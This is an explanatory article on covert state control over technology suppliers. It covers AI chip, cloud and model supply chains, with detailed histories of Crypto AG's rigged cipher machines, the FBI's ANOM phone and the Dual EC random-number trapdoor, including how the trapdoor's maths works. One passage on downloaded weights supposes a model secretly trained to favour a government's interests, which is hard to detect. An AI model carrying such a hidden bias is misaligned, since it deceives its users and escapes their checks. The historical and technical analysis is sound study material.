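# Covert state leverage over AI chip and model suppliers

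## What hidden state leverage over a supplier means

Governments buy much of their security and computing equipment from foreign companies. For example, a foreign ministry may order cipher machines from abroad, and a health service may run an AI model on an American firm's servers. The buyer can test whether a product works but cannot check everything it does. A modern processor holds billions of transistors, its firmware arrives as machine code, and an AI model consists of learned numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads source code. So the buyer ends up trusting the supplier, the firm that designs, makes or runs the technology. The supplier must obey the law of its home state, which may take an interest in what the buyer writes, computes or depends on.

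Leverage here means the ability to change what a supplier builds, sells, discloses or switches off. It is covert when someone hides its existence or its use from the customers it affects. Leverage exists before anyone uses it. A government that secretly buys a cipher company has covert leverage from the day of the purchase, even if it never alters a product. US rules on foreign investment treat control the same way. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, part of the online federal regulations, defines it as the power to decide important matters in a company "whether or not exercised".

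Most scholarship on this kind of power concerns leverage that everyone can see. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how states exploit global networks of finance and information for strategic advantage. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the condition as one in which an actor's position in a network gives it a bargaining advantage over others, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the idea to AI. A state at the hub of a network can cut others off, which is the chokepoint effect, or watch their traffic, which is the panopticon effect. Watching is much easier to conceal, because customers notice at once when they lose a service but may never find out that someone has copied their messages.

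States also have a good reason to hide leverage, because customers who know about it start looking for alternatives, as the history of satellite navigation suggests. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and it kept the ability to deny the service after it stopped doing so in 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial drove Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou.

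### Ownership, procurement and access

A state can gain leverage over a supplier through ownership, by holding shares or special voting rights or by controlling whoever holds the shares. The American and West German intelligence services did this when they secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The size of a stake is a poor guide to the leverage it carries. In the US investment rule's worked examples, a foreign fund with 7 percent of the votes controls a company because it also has the right to end the company's significant contracts, while a foreign investor with 13 percent and one of seven board seats does not. In two other examples, five foreign investors together hold half of a company, and they control it only if they have an informal arrangement to vote as a block. A share register may not show such an arrangement, so investigators look for the beneficial owner,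 the person or body that ultimately controls the company, even if the register names someone else.

In the procurement route, a state influences a supplier through contracts, purchasing rules and the promise of business or the threat of withdrawing it. A defence ministry that buys a third of a company's radios can, without owning any shares, make its next order conditional on a design change. The company may then sell the changed design to all its customers, because one product line is cheaper than two. US officials who clear companies for classified work treat such dependence as a channel of influence. The remedies in eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* include reducing a company's foreign income and demonstrating that it could stay in business without the foreign interest.

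In the access route, a state reaches a product, its data or its controls by legal order, agreement or technical means. A court may order an email company to copy a customer's messages and forbid it to tell the customer. Or an intelligence service may plant a backdoor, which is a concealed way into a system, or a concealed behaviour of it, to which the user has not agreed. The company's owners and managers do not change, so the official tests of foreign control are of little help. The US procurement rule *904.7101 Definitions* comes close to describing the three routes in its phrase "by any means, e.g., ownership, contract, or operation of law", but it covers only the power to influence who a company's officers and directors are. A service that steals a supplier's signing keys can send that company's customers a false update without influencing anyone at the company.

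### Hidden from whom

*Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), written for Congress, explains how US law distinguishes covert actions from clandestine operations. People can see the effects of a covert action abroad, but the government intends that its own role will not be apparent. In a clandestine operation, the activity itself is concealed. The statutory definition of covert action is narrower than ordinary usage because it excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. It would probably exclude a cipher company that a state runs to read other countries' messages. The distinction matters little to a customer who does not know who owns the supplier or what it does with the data, so covert leverage here includes both kinds of concealment.

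It is more useful to ask who knows about the leverage. In *Deep Secrecy*, a legal study of government secrets, Pozen (2010) ranks secrets by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they know it. A secret is deep if outsiders do not suspect that it exists, and shallow if they know that someone is withholding something but not what it is. Pozen takes these terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who observed that a deep secret never prompts its target to go looking for it.

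State leverage over a supplier may be hidden from its customers, its staff, its home state, the general public, or any combination of these. Ignorance among the staff makes it especially hard for a customer to confirm a suspicion, because an engineer who has never heard of the arrangement will deny it in good faith. The home state may not know either, if a foreign intelligence service buys a firm in a neutral country. Leverage that is hidden from the public but known to the customer is not covert in the sense used here. For example, if a ministry privately agrees to let an ally monitor its telephone exchanges, its citizens may have a serious grievance, but the leverage is not covert because the ministry is the customer and knows what it bought.

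Hardly any secret is deep if it is described generally enough, which Pozen calls the problem of specification. Everyone knows that intelligence services intercept communications, but a buyer can know this without knowing that an intelligence service owns a particular supplier, and only the ownership would have changed the decision to buy.

Of the three cases that test the definition, a supplier secretly owned by a state is the clear one. Its customers have no reason to suspect the leverage, so they cannot account for the risk in the price they pay or defend against it.

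A public legal power that officials use in secret is a harder case. Anyone can read the statute, so the customer knows that the leverage exists and can respond by encrypting its data or buying elsewhere. In Pozen's terms, published rules make a secret shallower because they tell outsiders how officials create secrets, even when the contents stay hidden. But the customer cannot tell whether an order names its own account. The leverage is therefore public but its use is covert, and critics of such a power have to specify whether they object to its existence or its secret use.

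A public shareholding can also be covert leverage, to the extent that unpublished terms give the holder more power than the published percentage suggests. The US government's announced stake in the chipmaker Intel is not covert merely because a government holds it. In another worked example in the US investment rule, a 9 percent holder controls a company because it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. A customer that could see the 9 percent stake but not the veto would badly misjudge who runs its supplier.

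### Four grades of evidence

The evidence for claims of hidden leverage varies widely in quality. Documented evidence consists of records or admissions, such as a contract, a court order or an official's acknowledgement. Technical evidence is something examiners found in the product. An official allegation is a government's assertion without the underlying proof. An inference rests only on motive, law or ownership, such as reasoning that a state may have compelled a firm because it could do so and would benefit.

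These kinds of evidence tend to prove different things, so they don't form a ranking with documents at the top. An examiner who finds a weakness in a chip has shown that it exists, often without learning who put it there or whether it was a mistake. A leaked contract can show who asked for the weakness without showing whether anyone ever exploited it. The grade therefore applies to each separate claim (that the leverage exists, that a given state holds it, that the state used it) rather than to a case as a whole.

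Official findings need careful reading, because officials are often deciding a different question from the one the public assumes. Under the US rule for classified work, a company counts as being under foreign influence even if the foreign interest "is not currently exercising the power, but could". Officials weigh several factors together, including the foreign interest's position in the company and the record of espionage against American targets. This is a sensible way to decide whom to trust with secrets, but it means a government can be right to exclude a supplier without any evidence that it has done something wrong.

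Secrecy also makes a lack of proof hard to interpret. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a product contains a backdoor, and an inspection finds nothing. If the inspection had a 90 percent chance of catching a real backdoor, the buyer's estimate should fall to about 1 percent. If it had only a 10 percent chance, the estimate should fall only slightly, to about 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but a well-made backdoor in a complicated chip might well be closer to the second case. Even then, anyone who would treat a discovery as evidence for a backdoor must treat a failed search as at least slight evidence against one, not as proof of skilful hiding. The lack of proof is stronger evidence against a backdoor when many people would have to know about it, since, as Pozen points out, each additional person could leak the secret.

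An official's confident accusation can also be weak evidence. An official with classified proof may be unable to publish it, and would then sound much like one who wants to help a domestic competitor or gain something in a trade negotiation. The more likely officials were to make the accusation even if it were false, the less weight the buyer should give it.

### The AI supply chain

An AI service reaches its user through a chain of firms. A chip designer develops the accelerator, the specialised processor that does the calculations, and a foundry manufactures it. A server maker installs it in a machine with memory, networking and power. A cloud operator runs those machines in data centres and rents them out. A model developer uses them to train a model, then sells access to it or publishes it. Each firm's position gives it different abilities, which a state with leverage over that firm would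 also gain.

| Supplier | Could disclose | Could degrade | Could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Where a chip is and how it is running, if the chip or its software reports back | Speed or security, through the design, firmware or drivers | New chips, software updates, licences |
| Foundry | Its customers' chip designs | The circuit itself, during manufacture | Production capacity |
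| Server maker | Data within reach of the server's remote-management controller | Firmware and components on the circuit board | Repairs, spare parts, firmware updates |
| Cloud operator | Stored files, and data in use unless the customer has protected it | Speed, capacity, the separation between customers | The account and everything that runs on it |
| Model developer (remote service) | Prompts, uploaded documents, answers | The answers, for everybody or for selected users | Access to the model |

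These are abilities that any competent engineer would expect such firms to have. Having them is not evidence of misuse.

The damage a state could do through one firm depends on how many customers have an alternative. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu 2026), a single-author working paper, measures concentration across most of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, ten equal firms score 1,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The paper's figures date from July 2026, but most of the market data behind them describe 2025.

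One firm, in practice Nvidia, supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, so chip design is close to a monopoly. The Taiwanese company TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the advisory firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), using the same data, puts Samsung second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent. TSMC's share understates how much AI depends on it, because the total includes older kinds of chip for televisions and power supplies. Akimitsu, citing a 2021 study, puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 92 percent. TSMC also does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins an accelerator to its memory. Three firms make all of that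 high-bandwidth memory, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Akimitsu gives no figure for server makers.

Markets closer to the user are less concentrated. The three largest cloud operators together hold 63 percent of their market, which has a concentration index of 1,410. The index for model use is about 1,150, and no provider has more than 19 percent. The model figures come from a single routing service, OpenRouter, and may not represent use in general.

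However, a customer comparing a dozen developers may be choosing between only two home states, so state leverage is better judged by counting countries than firms. When Akimitsu groups frontier models by the organisation that produced them, the concentration index for 2025 is around 490, equivalent to about twenty developers with equal shares. When he groups them by the developer's nationality, the index for 2026 is about 5,539, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models and is provisional. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones released 68. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about 90 percent.

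The dozen may also share suppliers further down the supply chain. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several models can depend on the same cloud operator or accelerator. He adds that a customer that has fitted its data, security procedures and staff skills to one provider may face substantial costs if it leaves, so it cannot always switch in practice, even when a second supplier exists.

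Chip manufacture is the most concentrated part of the chain, but it is also where the supplier sees the least of the customer's data. TSMC could stop a country's supply of accelerators but could not hand over that country's prompts. The cloud operators and model developers that do handle prompts face more competition, but most of them answer to the same one or two governments. Concentration measures exposure, but it does not establish that a state has obtained leverage over any of these firms.

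### Downloaded weights and remote models

The last row of the table applies only to a model that the user reaches over the internet. Every prompt then travels to computers that the developer or its cloud operator controls, and the developer can alter or end the service whenever it likes or its home state requires. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. Customers can run these open-weight models on their own machines, where the developer cannot see the prompts or recall the file. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this as the main hedge for states that have no frontier developer of their own. They advise such states to keep lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them, since a government could still restrict the websites that distribute the weights or the release of later versions.

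That capacity is expensive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced as an open-weight model in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than any single accelerator can hold in memory. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running such models on sensitive government work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A customer that pays for one is free of the model developer's control over the service, but it still needs accelerators, probably Nvidia's, and a cloud operator if it rents them.

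Downloading a model also doesn't remove anything the developer put into the weights before publishing them. If someone had trained the model to secretly favour a particular government's interests, it would continue to do so on a computer with no internet connection. This would be difficult to detect, because nobody can read a model's weights in any ordinary sense. But the owner of a copy can at least test it for months knowing that nobody has changed it between tests, while the user of a remote model has to take the developer's word for that.

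## Crypto AG: a cipher-machine maker secretly owned by two intelligence services

Crypto AG made cipher machines, which encrypt messages, and sold them to foreign ministries, armies and spy services around the world until 2018. Boris Hagelin founded the company in the early 1950s in the Swiss canton of Zug. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it in equal shares. The two agencies decided which algorithms went into the machines, so they could read the messages of the governments that bought them. They called the company Minerva, and the operation first Thesaurus and later Rubicon.

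The ownership became public in February 2020, when the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on two internal histories they had obtained. The Post's article was *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), which the Daily Herald reprinted as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. CIA historians completed the longer history, at 96 pages, in 2004, and German intelligence officials compiled the other, an oral history, in 2008. The person who supplied them insisted that only excerpts be published. Officials in both countries declined to comment but did not dispute that the documents were genuine.

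The other main source is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services. Its members obtained the CIA history from the Swiss intelligence service, questioned 32 current and former officials, and read Swiss files going back to the 1970s. They had no doubt that the history was authentic, though some of its details about Switzerland were demonstrably wrong. The history is therefore strong evidence of what the CIA did, because it amounts to an admission. It is weaker evidence of what other people knew, and of how valuable the operation was, since people who have run an operation for decades tend to judge it favorably.

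### From a handshake to a purchase

Hagelin, a Swede born in Russia, made his fortune from the American army. A factory in New York State built about 140,000 of his hand-cranked M-209 cipher machines during the Second World War. An enemy could break M-209 messages within hours, but by then most battlefield orders were out of date. In the early 1950s Hagelin designed a much better machine, the CX-52, which briefly defeated American codebreakers. They already could not read Soviet, Chinese or North Korean ciphers, and now any government with enough money could buy a machine that might be just as hard to break.

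The United States owned no shares in Hagelin's company but could influence him in other ways. He was fond of the country and hoped it would remain a major customer. American officials also hinted that they could ruin his market by selling off surplus M-209s. His close friend William Friedman was the leading American cryptologist of the day. In 1951, over dinner at a Washington club, Hagelin agreed with Friedman to sell his most sophisticated models only to countries the United States approved. Other buyers would get older, weaker machines, and the Americans would compensate him for the lost sales with as much as $700,000 up front.

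Historians disagree on the date of the agreement. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, puts it in 1953. *Crypto AG*, a company history from Crypto Museum, a Dutch museum of cipher equipment, puts it in 1951 and cites an American report from April of that year that mentions negotiations with Hagelin. The agreement was unwritten and the two sides revised it several times, so the dates may refer to different versions. By February 1954 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, was worried about Hagelin's new machines and authorised Friedman to make him another proposal. Friedman was to write from his home address on his own stationery to avoid attracting attention.

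The CIA history describes a relationship that grew steadily closer. Dobson and colleagues describe a more strained one, in which the NSA withheld information that Hagelin needed, Hagelin grew tired of the limits on his sales, and the NSA withdrew in the late 1950s. The CIA then took over. In 1960 it paid Hagelin $855,000 under a "licensing agreement" to renew his commitment, and added a retainer of $70,000 a year. It also began giving the company $10,000 at a time for marketing, so that governments would buy from Crypto rather than from a competitor the CIA had no influence over.

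Until the mid-1960s, the Americans had only kept good machines away from certain buyers. By then electronic circuits were replacing mechanical wheels, and Hagelin needed outside help with the new technology, which the NSA provided. In 1967, three years before the American government owned any of the Swiss company, Crypto launched the H-460, an all-electronic machine whose inner workings were designed entirely by the NSA.

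The purchase made this arrangement permanent. Hagelin was nearly 80, and American officials considered his son Bo, the natural heir, too unpredictable to be told the secret. In 1967 French intelligence offered to buy the company together with the Germans, but Hagelin turned them down and told the CIA. Two years later the head of West Germany's cipher service asked the Americans if they wanted to join a bid. According to Dobson and colleagues, the NSA initially opposed buying the company because it thought Crypto's customers were so careless that their messages would be readable anyway. The CIA went ahead on the condition that the French stayed out. In June 1970 it agreed with the BND to buy the company for about $5.75 million, with each paying half.

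### How the owner stayed hidden

Marxer and Goop, a law firm in Liechtenstein, concealed the new owners behind a series of shell companies and bearer shares. A bearer share belongs to whoever physically holds the certificate, and the company that issues it keeps no register of owners' names. The law firm received an annual salary, which according to the BND history was "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance".

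The company had a normal board of directors, but only one member knew about the CIA: Sture Nyberg, who also ran the business day to day. The BND kept the accounts and delivered the CIA's share of the profits in cash in an underground car park. The German conglomerate Siemens advised the company on business and technical matters for 5 percent of its sales. This arrangement let executives tell the staff that the strange algorithms arriving from outside were part of Siemens's consulting work.

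In 1994, after newspapers had accused Crypto of working for foreign spies, the Swiss federal police tried to find out who owned it. They questioned current and former employees, directors and advisers, and traced the ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German money in it. The justice ministry urged Georg Stucky, a member of parliament who sat on Crypto's board, to use his influence to clear the matter up. In their final report of May 1995, the police conceded that they had not identified the real owners. According to the CIA history, Crypto's management had told Stucky the truth in the spring of 1994. In 2020 he told the Swiss parliament's Control Delegation (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation) that he had never known. A foreign customer without police powers had little hope of identifying the beneficial owner from company records.

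### How ownership became readable messages

An electronic cipher machine of this kind uses a secret key to generate a long stream of characters that look random. The sender's machine combines each character of the message with the next character of the stream. The recipient's machine uses the same key to generate the same stream and remove it. A codebreaker can read the intercepted text only if they can predict the stream.

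In the mid-1960s Peter Jenks, a senior NSA analyst, realised that a clever mathematician could design a circuit whose stream of digits seemed endless and random but repeated soon enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. A stream can also be predictable long before it repeats. A textbook example, not a description of any Crypto machine, is a circuit that remembers its last 50 binary digits and computes each new digit from whether the sum of a fixed selection of them is odd or even. With a well-chosen selection, the stream runs for about 10^15 digits before repeating. Ones and zeros occur almost equally often, as do the various short patterns, so the stream passes the simplest statistical tests. Yet anyone who obtains 100 consecutive digits can work out which of the 50 positions the circuit uses, and so predict the rest of the stream, because the last 50 of those digits give 50 linear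 equations for 50 unknowns.

A codebreaker can obtain those 100 digits by guessing part of a message, since diplomatic telegrams are full of standard phrases. Subtracting a correct guess from the intercepted text leaves the stream. A competent examiner would know to look for this weakness, so deceiving competent customers required hiding the structure more deeply. According to the BND history, the partners required their rigged algorithms to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if someone did find the flaw, easy to pass off as a programming or user error. The later Dual EC generator was similarly suspected of producing output that looked random to everyone except its designer.

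The machines did not transmit their keys, and the NSA still had to intercept the messages by radio or, later, from cables. It could then decrypt them faster, sometimes taking seconds for a task that could have taken months.

The designs came from the NSA and its German counterpart. From 1979 they reached the factory through Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whom the two services had recruited and installed as Crypto's "scientific adviser". Every six weeks he left Zug to meet secretly with the government cryptologists and agree on changes, then brought the plans back for Crypto's engineers to build. His academic reputation made it hard for anyone in the research department to argue with him.

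Crypto always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest. The partners often quarrelled over which governments counted as friendly. The Americans wanted to sell rigged machines to almost anyone who could be deceived into buying them, which dismayed the Germans. The Americans' targets included Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, all members of NATO at some point during the operation. Buyers could not see this dispute, and comparing a machine with a neighbour's might not have exposed the rigging, because both machines could have been weak.

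### The employees who noticed

By the mid-1970s Crypto had more than 250 employees, but only a handful of senior people knew who owned it. The rest designed, sold and repaired the machines in good faith. Those who travelled abroad were at some risk, because a host government might discover that the machines were rigged.

The secret was hardest to keep from the engineers, because they could examine the algorithms. Peter Frutiger had long suspected that the company was working with German intelligence. On trips to Damascus to handle customer complaints, he apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission, and the NSA objected that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, who knew the secret, fired him in 1977. The CIA was furious with Wagner, because an engineer who had worked out the truth was less of a risk while the company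 still employed him. That year, a former head of research and development at Crypto told the Swiss federal police that the company belonged to German and American intelligence and weakened its export machines on their orders. The Swiss delegation did not name this man, but the date and the accusation make it plausible that he was Frutiger.

In 1978 Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer who had worked in radio astronomy in the United States. NSA officials warned that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, tested a teletype machine called the HC-570 and concluded that they could break it by comparing just 100 characters of enciphered text with the original message. Caflisch later designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it could not break. Fifty machines containing it had left the production line before executives noticed. The executives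 put the rigged algorithm back into the rest of the batch and sold the first fifty to banks.

Wagner eventually told some of the researchers that Crypto "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government restricted the firm's technology, which was close enough to the truth to stop most of their questions. Spoerndli stayed for 16 years. He says he sometimes told himself it might be better if the Americans knew what third-world dictators were doing, and now calls that a cheap excuse. The tests he and Caflisch ran are evidence, independent of the leaked histories, that at least one product was weak, but they do not show who weakened it.

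### What the services could read

At times, including in the 1980s, messages from Crypto machines made up about 40 percent of the foreign government communications that the NSA decoded, according to the CIA history. In the early 1980s they supplied more than half of the intelligence from the NSA group that covered the world outside the Soviet Union and Asia. During the Iran–Iraq war, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent on Crypto machines and could read 80 to 90 percent of Iran's communications. These figures are an agency's own account of its success, and nobody outside has checked them.

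Individual episodes help show what the access was worth. The NSA monitored Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's messages home from the Camp David peace talks in 1978. During the hostage crisis that began in Tehran the next year, President Carter often called the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, to ask how Iran was reacting. Inman recalls that he could answer about 85 percent of the time, because Iran and its go-between, Algeria, both used Crypto machines. During the Falklands War in 1982, the United States gave Britain intelligence about Argentina, although the CIA history does not record what it contained. Dobson and colleagues also list the 1956 Suez crisis, but Hagelin was then only restricting sales, so any benefit would have come from customers left with older machines.

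The Soviet Union and China, the states that mattered most to Washington, never bought from Crypto because they suspected its Western ties. American analysts learned about them indirectly, from what other governments wrote after dealing with them.

The number of customer countries also varies between accounts. The Daily Herald gives more than 120, while Dobson and colleagues give over sixty. The figures are compatible. The larger is described as covering sales well into the twenty-first century, and the smaller probably counts only the customers named in the leaked documents. Neither figure shows how many governments were deceived, because some customers, including Switzerland, received secure machines.

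### Suspicion, and the customers who stayed

The secret leaked repeatedly. Documents that became public in the 1970s contained incriminating letters between Friedman and Hagelin. In 1982 Argentina became convinced that its Crypto machines had helped the British. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and told the Argentines that the NSA had probably cracked an outdated speech scrambler, but that their main machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying from Crypto. In 1986 President Reagan said he had proof of Libya's part in the bombing of a Berlin discotheque. He described messages between Tripoli and its East Berlin embassy in enough detail to make clear that someone had decoded them, and Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines.

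In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto's best salesmen, in Tehran. He spent nine months in prison, where his interrogators questioned him about weaknesses in the machines. He knew of none. Crypto paid $1 million for his release in January 1993. The money came secretly from the BND, because the CIA refused to contribute to what it regarded as a ransom. Crypto dismissed Bühler a few months later, and he took his suspicions to the press. The chief executive, Michael Grupe, went on Swiss television to deny accusations he knew to be true, and the CIA history says his performance may have saved the operation. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that NSA officials had visited Crypto in the mid-1970s posing as consultants from a front company, but had introduced themselves by their real names, which an employee wrote down.

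Afterward, at least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts with Crypto AG, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. Iran, which had imprisoned a man over its suspicions, started buying from the company again almost at once.

Crypto kept so many customers partly by bribing officials, spreading rumours about competitors and offering worried customers an upgraded model that was no more secure than the old one. Some buyers lacked the expertise to judge the machines' security. A company representative who went to Nigeria to find out why a large order had produced no intelligence found the machines in a warehouse, still in their boxes. Other governments never got round to replacing equipment that seemed to work.

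Customers were also reassured by each other's purchases. Andreas Linde, the Swedish entrepreneur who bought Crypto's international business in 2018, had heard the rumours but dismissed them because foreign governments were still buying the machines, and he assumed those governments had tested them thoroughly. If each government reasoned the same way, their continued purchases were evidence only that they trusted each other's tests.

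Switching suppliers might not have protected a suspicious government either, because other suppliers may also have been rigged. According to former Western intelligence officials, the CIA used money from Crypto to buy a second encryption company secretly and to prop up a third. Dobson and colleagues say the BND controlled four German makers of encryption technology, including AEG Telefunken and Rohde & Schwarz. In a 2007 fact sheet for the Swiss parliamentary delegation, officials stated that many manufacturers deliberately built weaknesses into machines for certain customers, and that American and allied services were behind the practice. The evidence for control of these other firms is much thinner than for Crypto.

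### The German exit and the sale of 2018

The Bühler affair ended the partnership. The Cold War was over, and German leaders feared outrage in Europe if the public learned they had been spying on allies. Dobson and colleagues add that the BND could not or would not provide the money Crypto now needed. In September 1993 the CIA agreed to buy the German share for $17 million. Some accounts date the exit to 1994, probably because the CIA became sole owner then.

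By the mid-1990s Crypto was losing money and would have gone out of business without American subsidies. Strong encryption was becoming available in ordinary software, and fewer governments needed a special machine. The CIA kept the company going because it still produced intelligence. In 2018 two buyers acquired its assets for an estimated total of $50 million to $70 million. Crypto's managers took over the Swiss business as CyOne Security, and Linde took the rest as Crypto International. The Liechtenstein law firm that had hidden the 1970 purchase handled the liquidation, and Linde says he never learned who the sellers were.

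The CIA history essentially stops with the German exit, though it describes the operation as "alive and well" at the turn of the century. The claim that the CIA remained the owner until 2018 comes instead from current and former officials who spoke to the journalists.

Linde's company did not survive the revelation. The Swiss economics ministry had already suspended the company's general export licence in December 2019, when officials knew the story was coming. According to Crypto Museum, the company laid off 83 of its 85 employees in July 2020. The parliamentary delegation concluded that the suspension had no legal justification and was apparently meant to avoid bad press.

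### What Swiss officials knew

After Crypto AG's secret ownership became public, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight body, found that some officials had known about it for decades but had kept it from almost everyone else in government.

After an insider's specific accusation in 1977, the federal police asked the army's signals office for help. In 1979 the office recommended buying a suspect machine abroad and taking it apart, but the government did not get one, from a neighbouring country, until 1982. Although the government had its own cryptologists, the office reported in 1983 that it could neither prove nor conclusively disprove tampering. The engineers had found that the circuit did not match the user manual, but either tampering or a careless manual could explain the mismatch. The machine may also have been one of the secure versions.

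In the autumn of 1993 the Swiss foreign intelligence service learned that American and German intelligence owned Crypto and that the company exported machines with breakable encryption. It did not tell the police, and it began collecting technical details of the weak machines so that it could read foreign messages too. When the police were investigating Crypto in 1994, the service told them it had no indication that foreign services were behind the company. The head of the service also kept what it knew from the then defence minister.

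The Americans later agreed to let the Swiss receive the information. In the delegation's view, this turned Swiss spying on a company into cooperation with its owners and made the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what Crypto did. The delegation concluded that the cooperation was lawful, but that its political consequences were too serious for an intelligence service to keep from its ministers. In 2017 the director of the service refused even to accept a written note on the subject, and no defence minister heard about it until 2019.

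According to the CIA history, Stucky told Kaspar Villiger, then defence minister, the secret of Crypto's ownership. But Villiger told the inquiry that he had probably discussed Crypto with Stucky and did not remember hearing who owned it. The delegation could not establish what the two men had discussed.

Every check indicated that Crypto had sold the Swiss authorities only secure machines, while another Swiss manufacturer, which the delegation did not name, had sold them insecure ones. The delegation attributed the security of these Crypto machines partly to Swiss cryptologists, who could test the machines and influence their design because the factory was in Switzerland. It recommended that the government stop buying encryption from foreign suppliers. Few of Crypto's customers could have followed that advice, since most bought from Switzerland because they had no encryption industry at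 home.

### ANOM: a product under state control from the start

Crypto AG was a real company with a good reputation before any intelligence service bought it. By contrast, the FBI controlled ANOM, an encrypted phone for criminals, before the first customer had one.

In 2018 the FBI shut down Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold encrypted phones to drug traffickers. A developer who had been working on a successor product offered it to the FBI in return for the chance of a lighter sentence. The FBI and the Australian police had him build a master key into it. Each message carried the means for investigators to decrypt it, and a copy went to a server they could access. This worked even if the encryption between users was sound, because the phone also sent the police a copy they could read.

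ANOM had no established reputation, so the developer offered the phones to distributors whom criminals already trusted. A trial with about 50 devices began in Australia in October 2018. By the time the police revealed the operation in June 2021, the company had supplied more than 12,000 devices to over 300 criminal groups in more than 100 countries, and the FBI had collected about 27 million messages. Police forces made more than 800 arrests. These figures come from the FBI, the US Justice Department and their partners, but outsiders can test the evidence through court cases built on the messages, an option nobody had with Crypto's decoded telegrams.

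The two operations also had different reasons for secrecy. The FBI wanted evidence for prosecutions, and to prosecute hundreds of people it would probably have to reveal eventually where the messages came from. It kept the secret for less than three years. The CIA wanted a steady supply of intelligence, so it had strong reason to keep the secret from the customers permanently.

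## Dual EC: a weakened standard spread through contracts and purchasing rules

The CIA and the BND could rig Crypto AG's machines because they owned the company. A government that influences a technical standard can weaken the products of many companies without owning any of them. Dual EC, short for Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, generates random numbers. The NSA designed it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, approved it in 2006. Anyone who knows a certain secret number can predict everything the generator produces. Outsiders have never proved that the NSA kept that number. Around 2012, an intruder changed the copy of Dual EC in the source code of Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, so that a different secret number would work.

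### Why encryption needs random numbers

When two computers set up an encrypted connection, they use random numbers to agree on a new secret key. An eavesdropper who can predict those numbers can calculate the key and read the traffic, however strong the cipher is.

A computer can collect only a little true randomness from its hardware, so it uses an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator to stretch this into a long series of numbers. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes the general design, in which the generator keeps a secret number called its state. At each request, it calculates a new state from the old one, then calculates an output from the new state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate the same numbers.

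Some of the generator's outputs become secret keys, while others are sent openly across the network as nonces, random numbers that a computer uses once so that no two sessions are the same. An eavesdropper can therefore see part of the generator's output. This is harmless if the generator is sound, because nobody can work out its internal state from an output.

### How the trapdoor works

Dual EC calculates with points on an elliptic curve, which is a curve with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P together gives the point sP. A computer can do this quickly even when s has nearly 80 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP. Recovering s is called the discrete logarithm problem, and much of modern encryption relies on its difficulty.

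The standard specifies two public points, P and Q. If the current state is s, and x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point, the generator calculates:

- output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits
- next state = x(sP)

On the curve that most products use, each output is 240 bits, or 30 bytes. The curve has a prime number of points, which guarantees that P is some multiple of Q. In other words, there is a number d for which P = dQ. Suppose an eavesdropper knows d and has reconstructed the point sQ from an output. Multiplying by d gives

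d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and the horizontal coordinate of sP is the next state. To take unrealistically small numbers, let d be 5 and the current state be 7. The generator reveals 7Q. The eavesdropper multiplies it by 5 to get 35Q, which is the same point as 7P. They have not learned that the state was 7, but they now have the next state and can calculate every later one.

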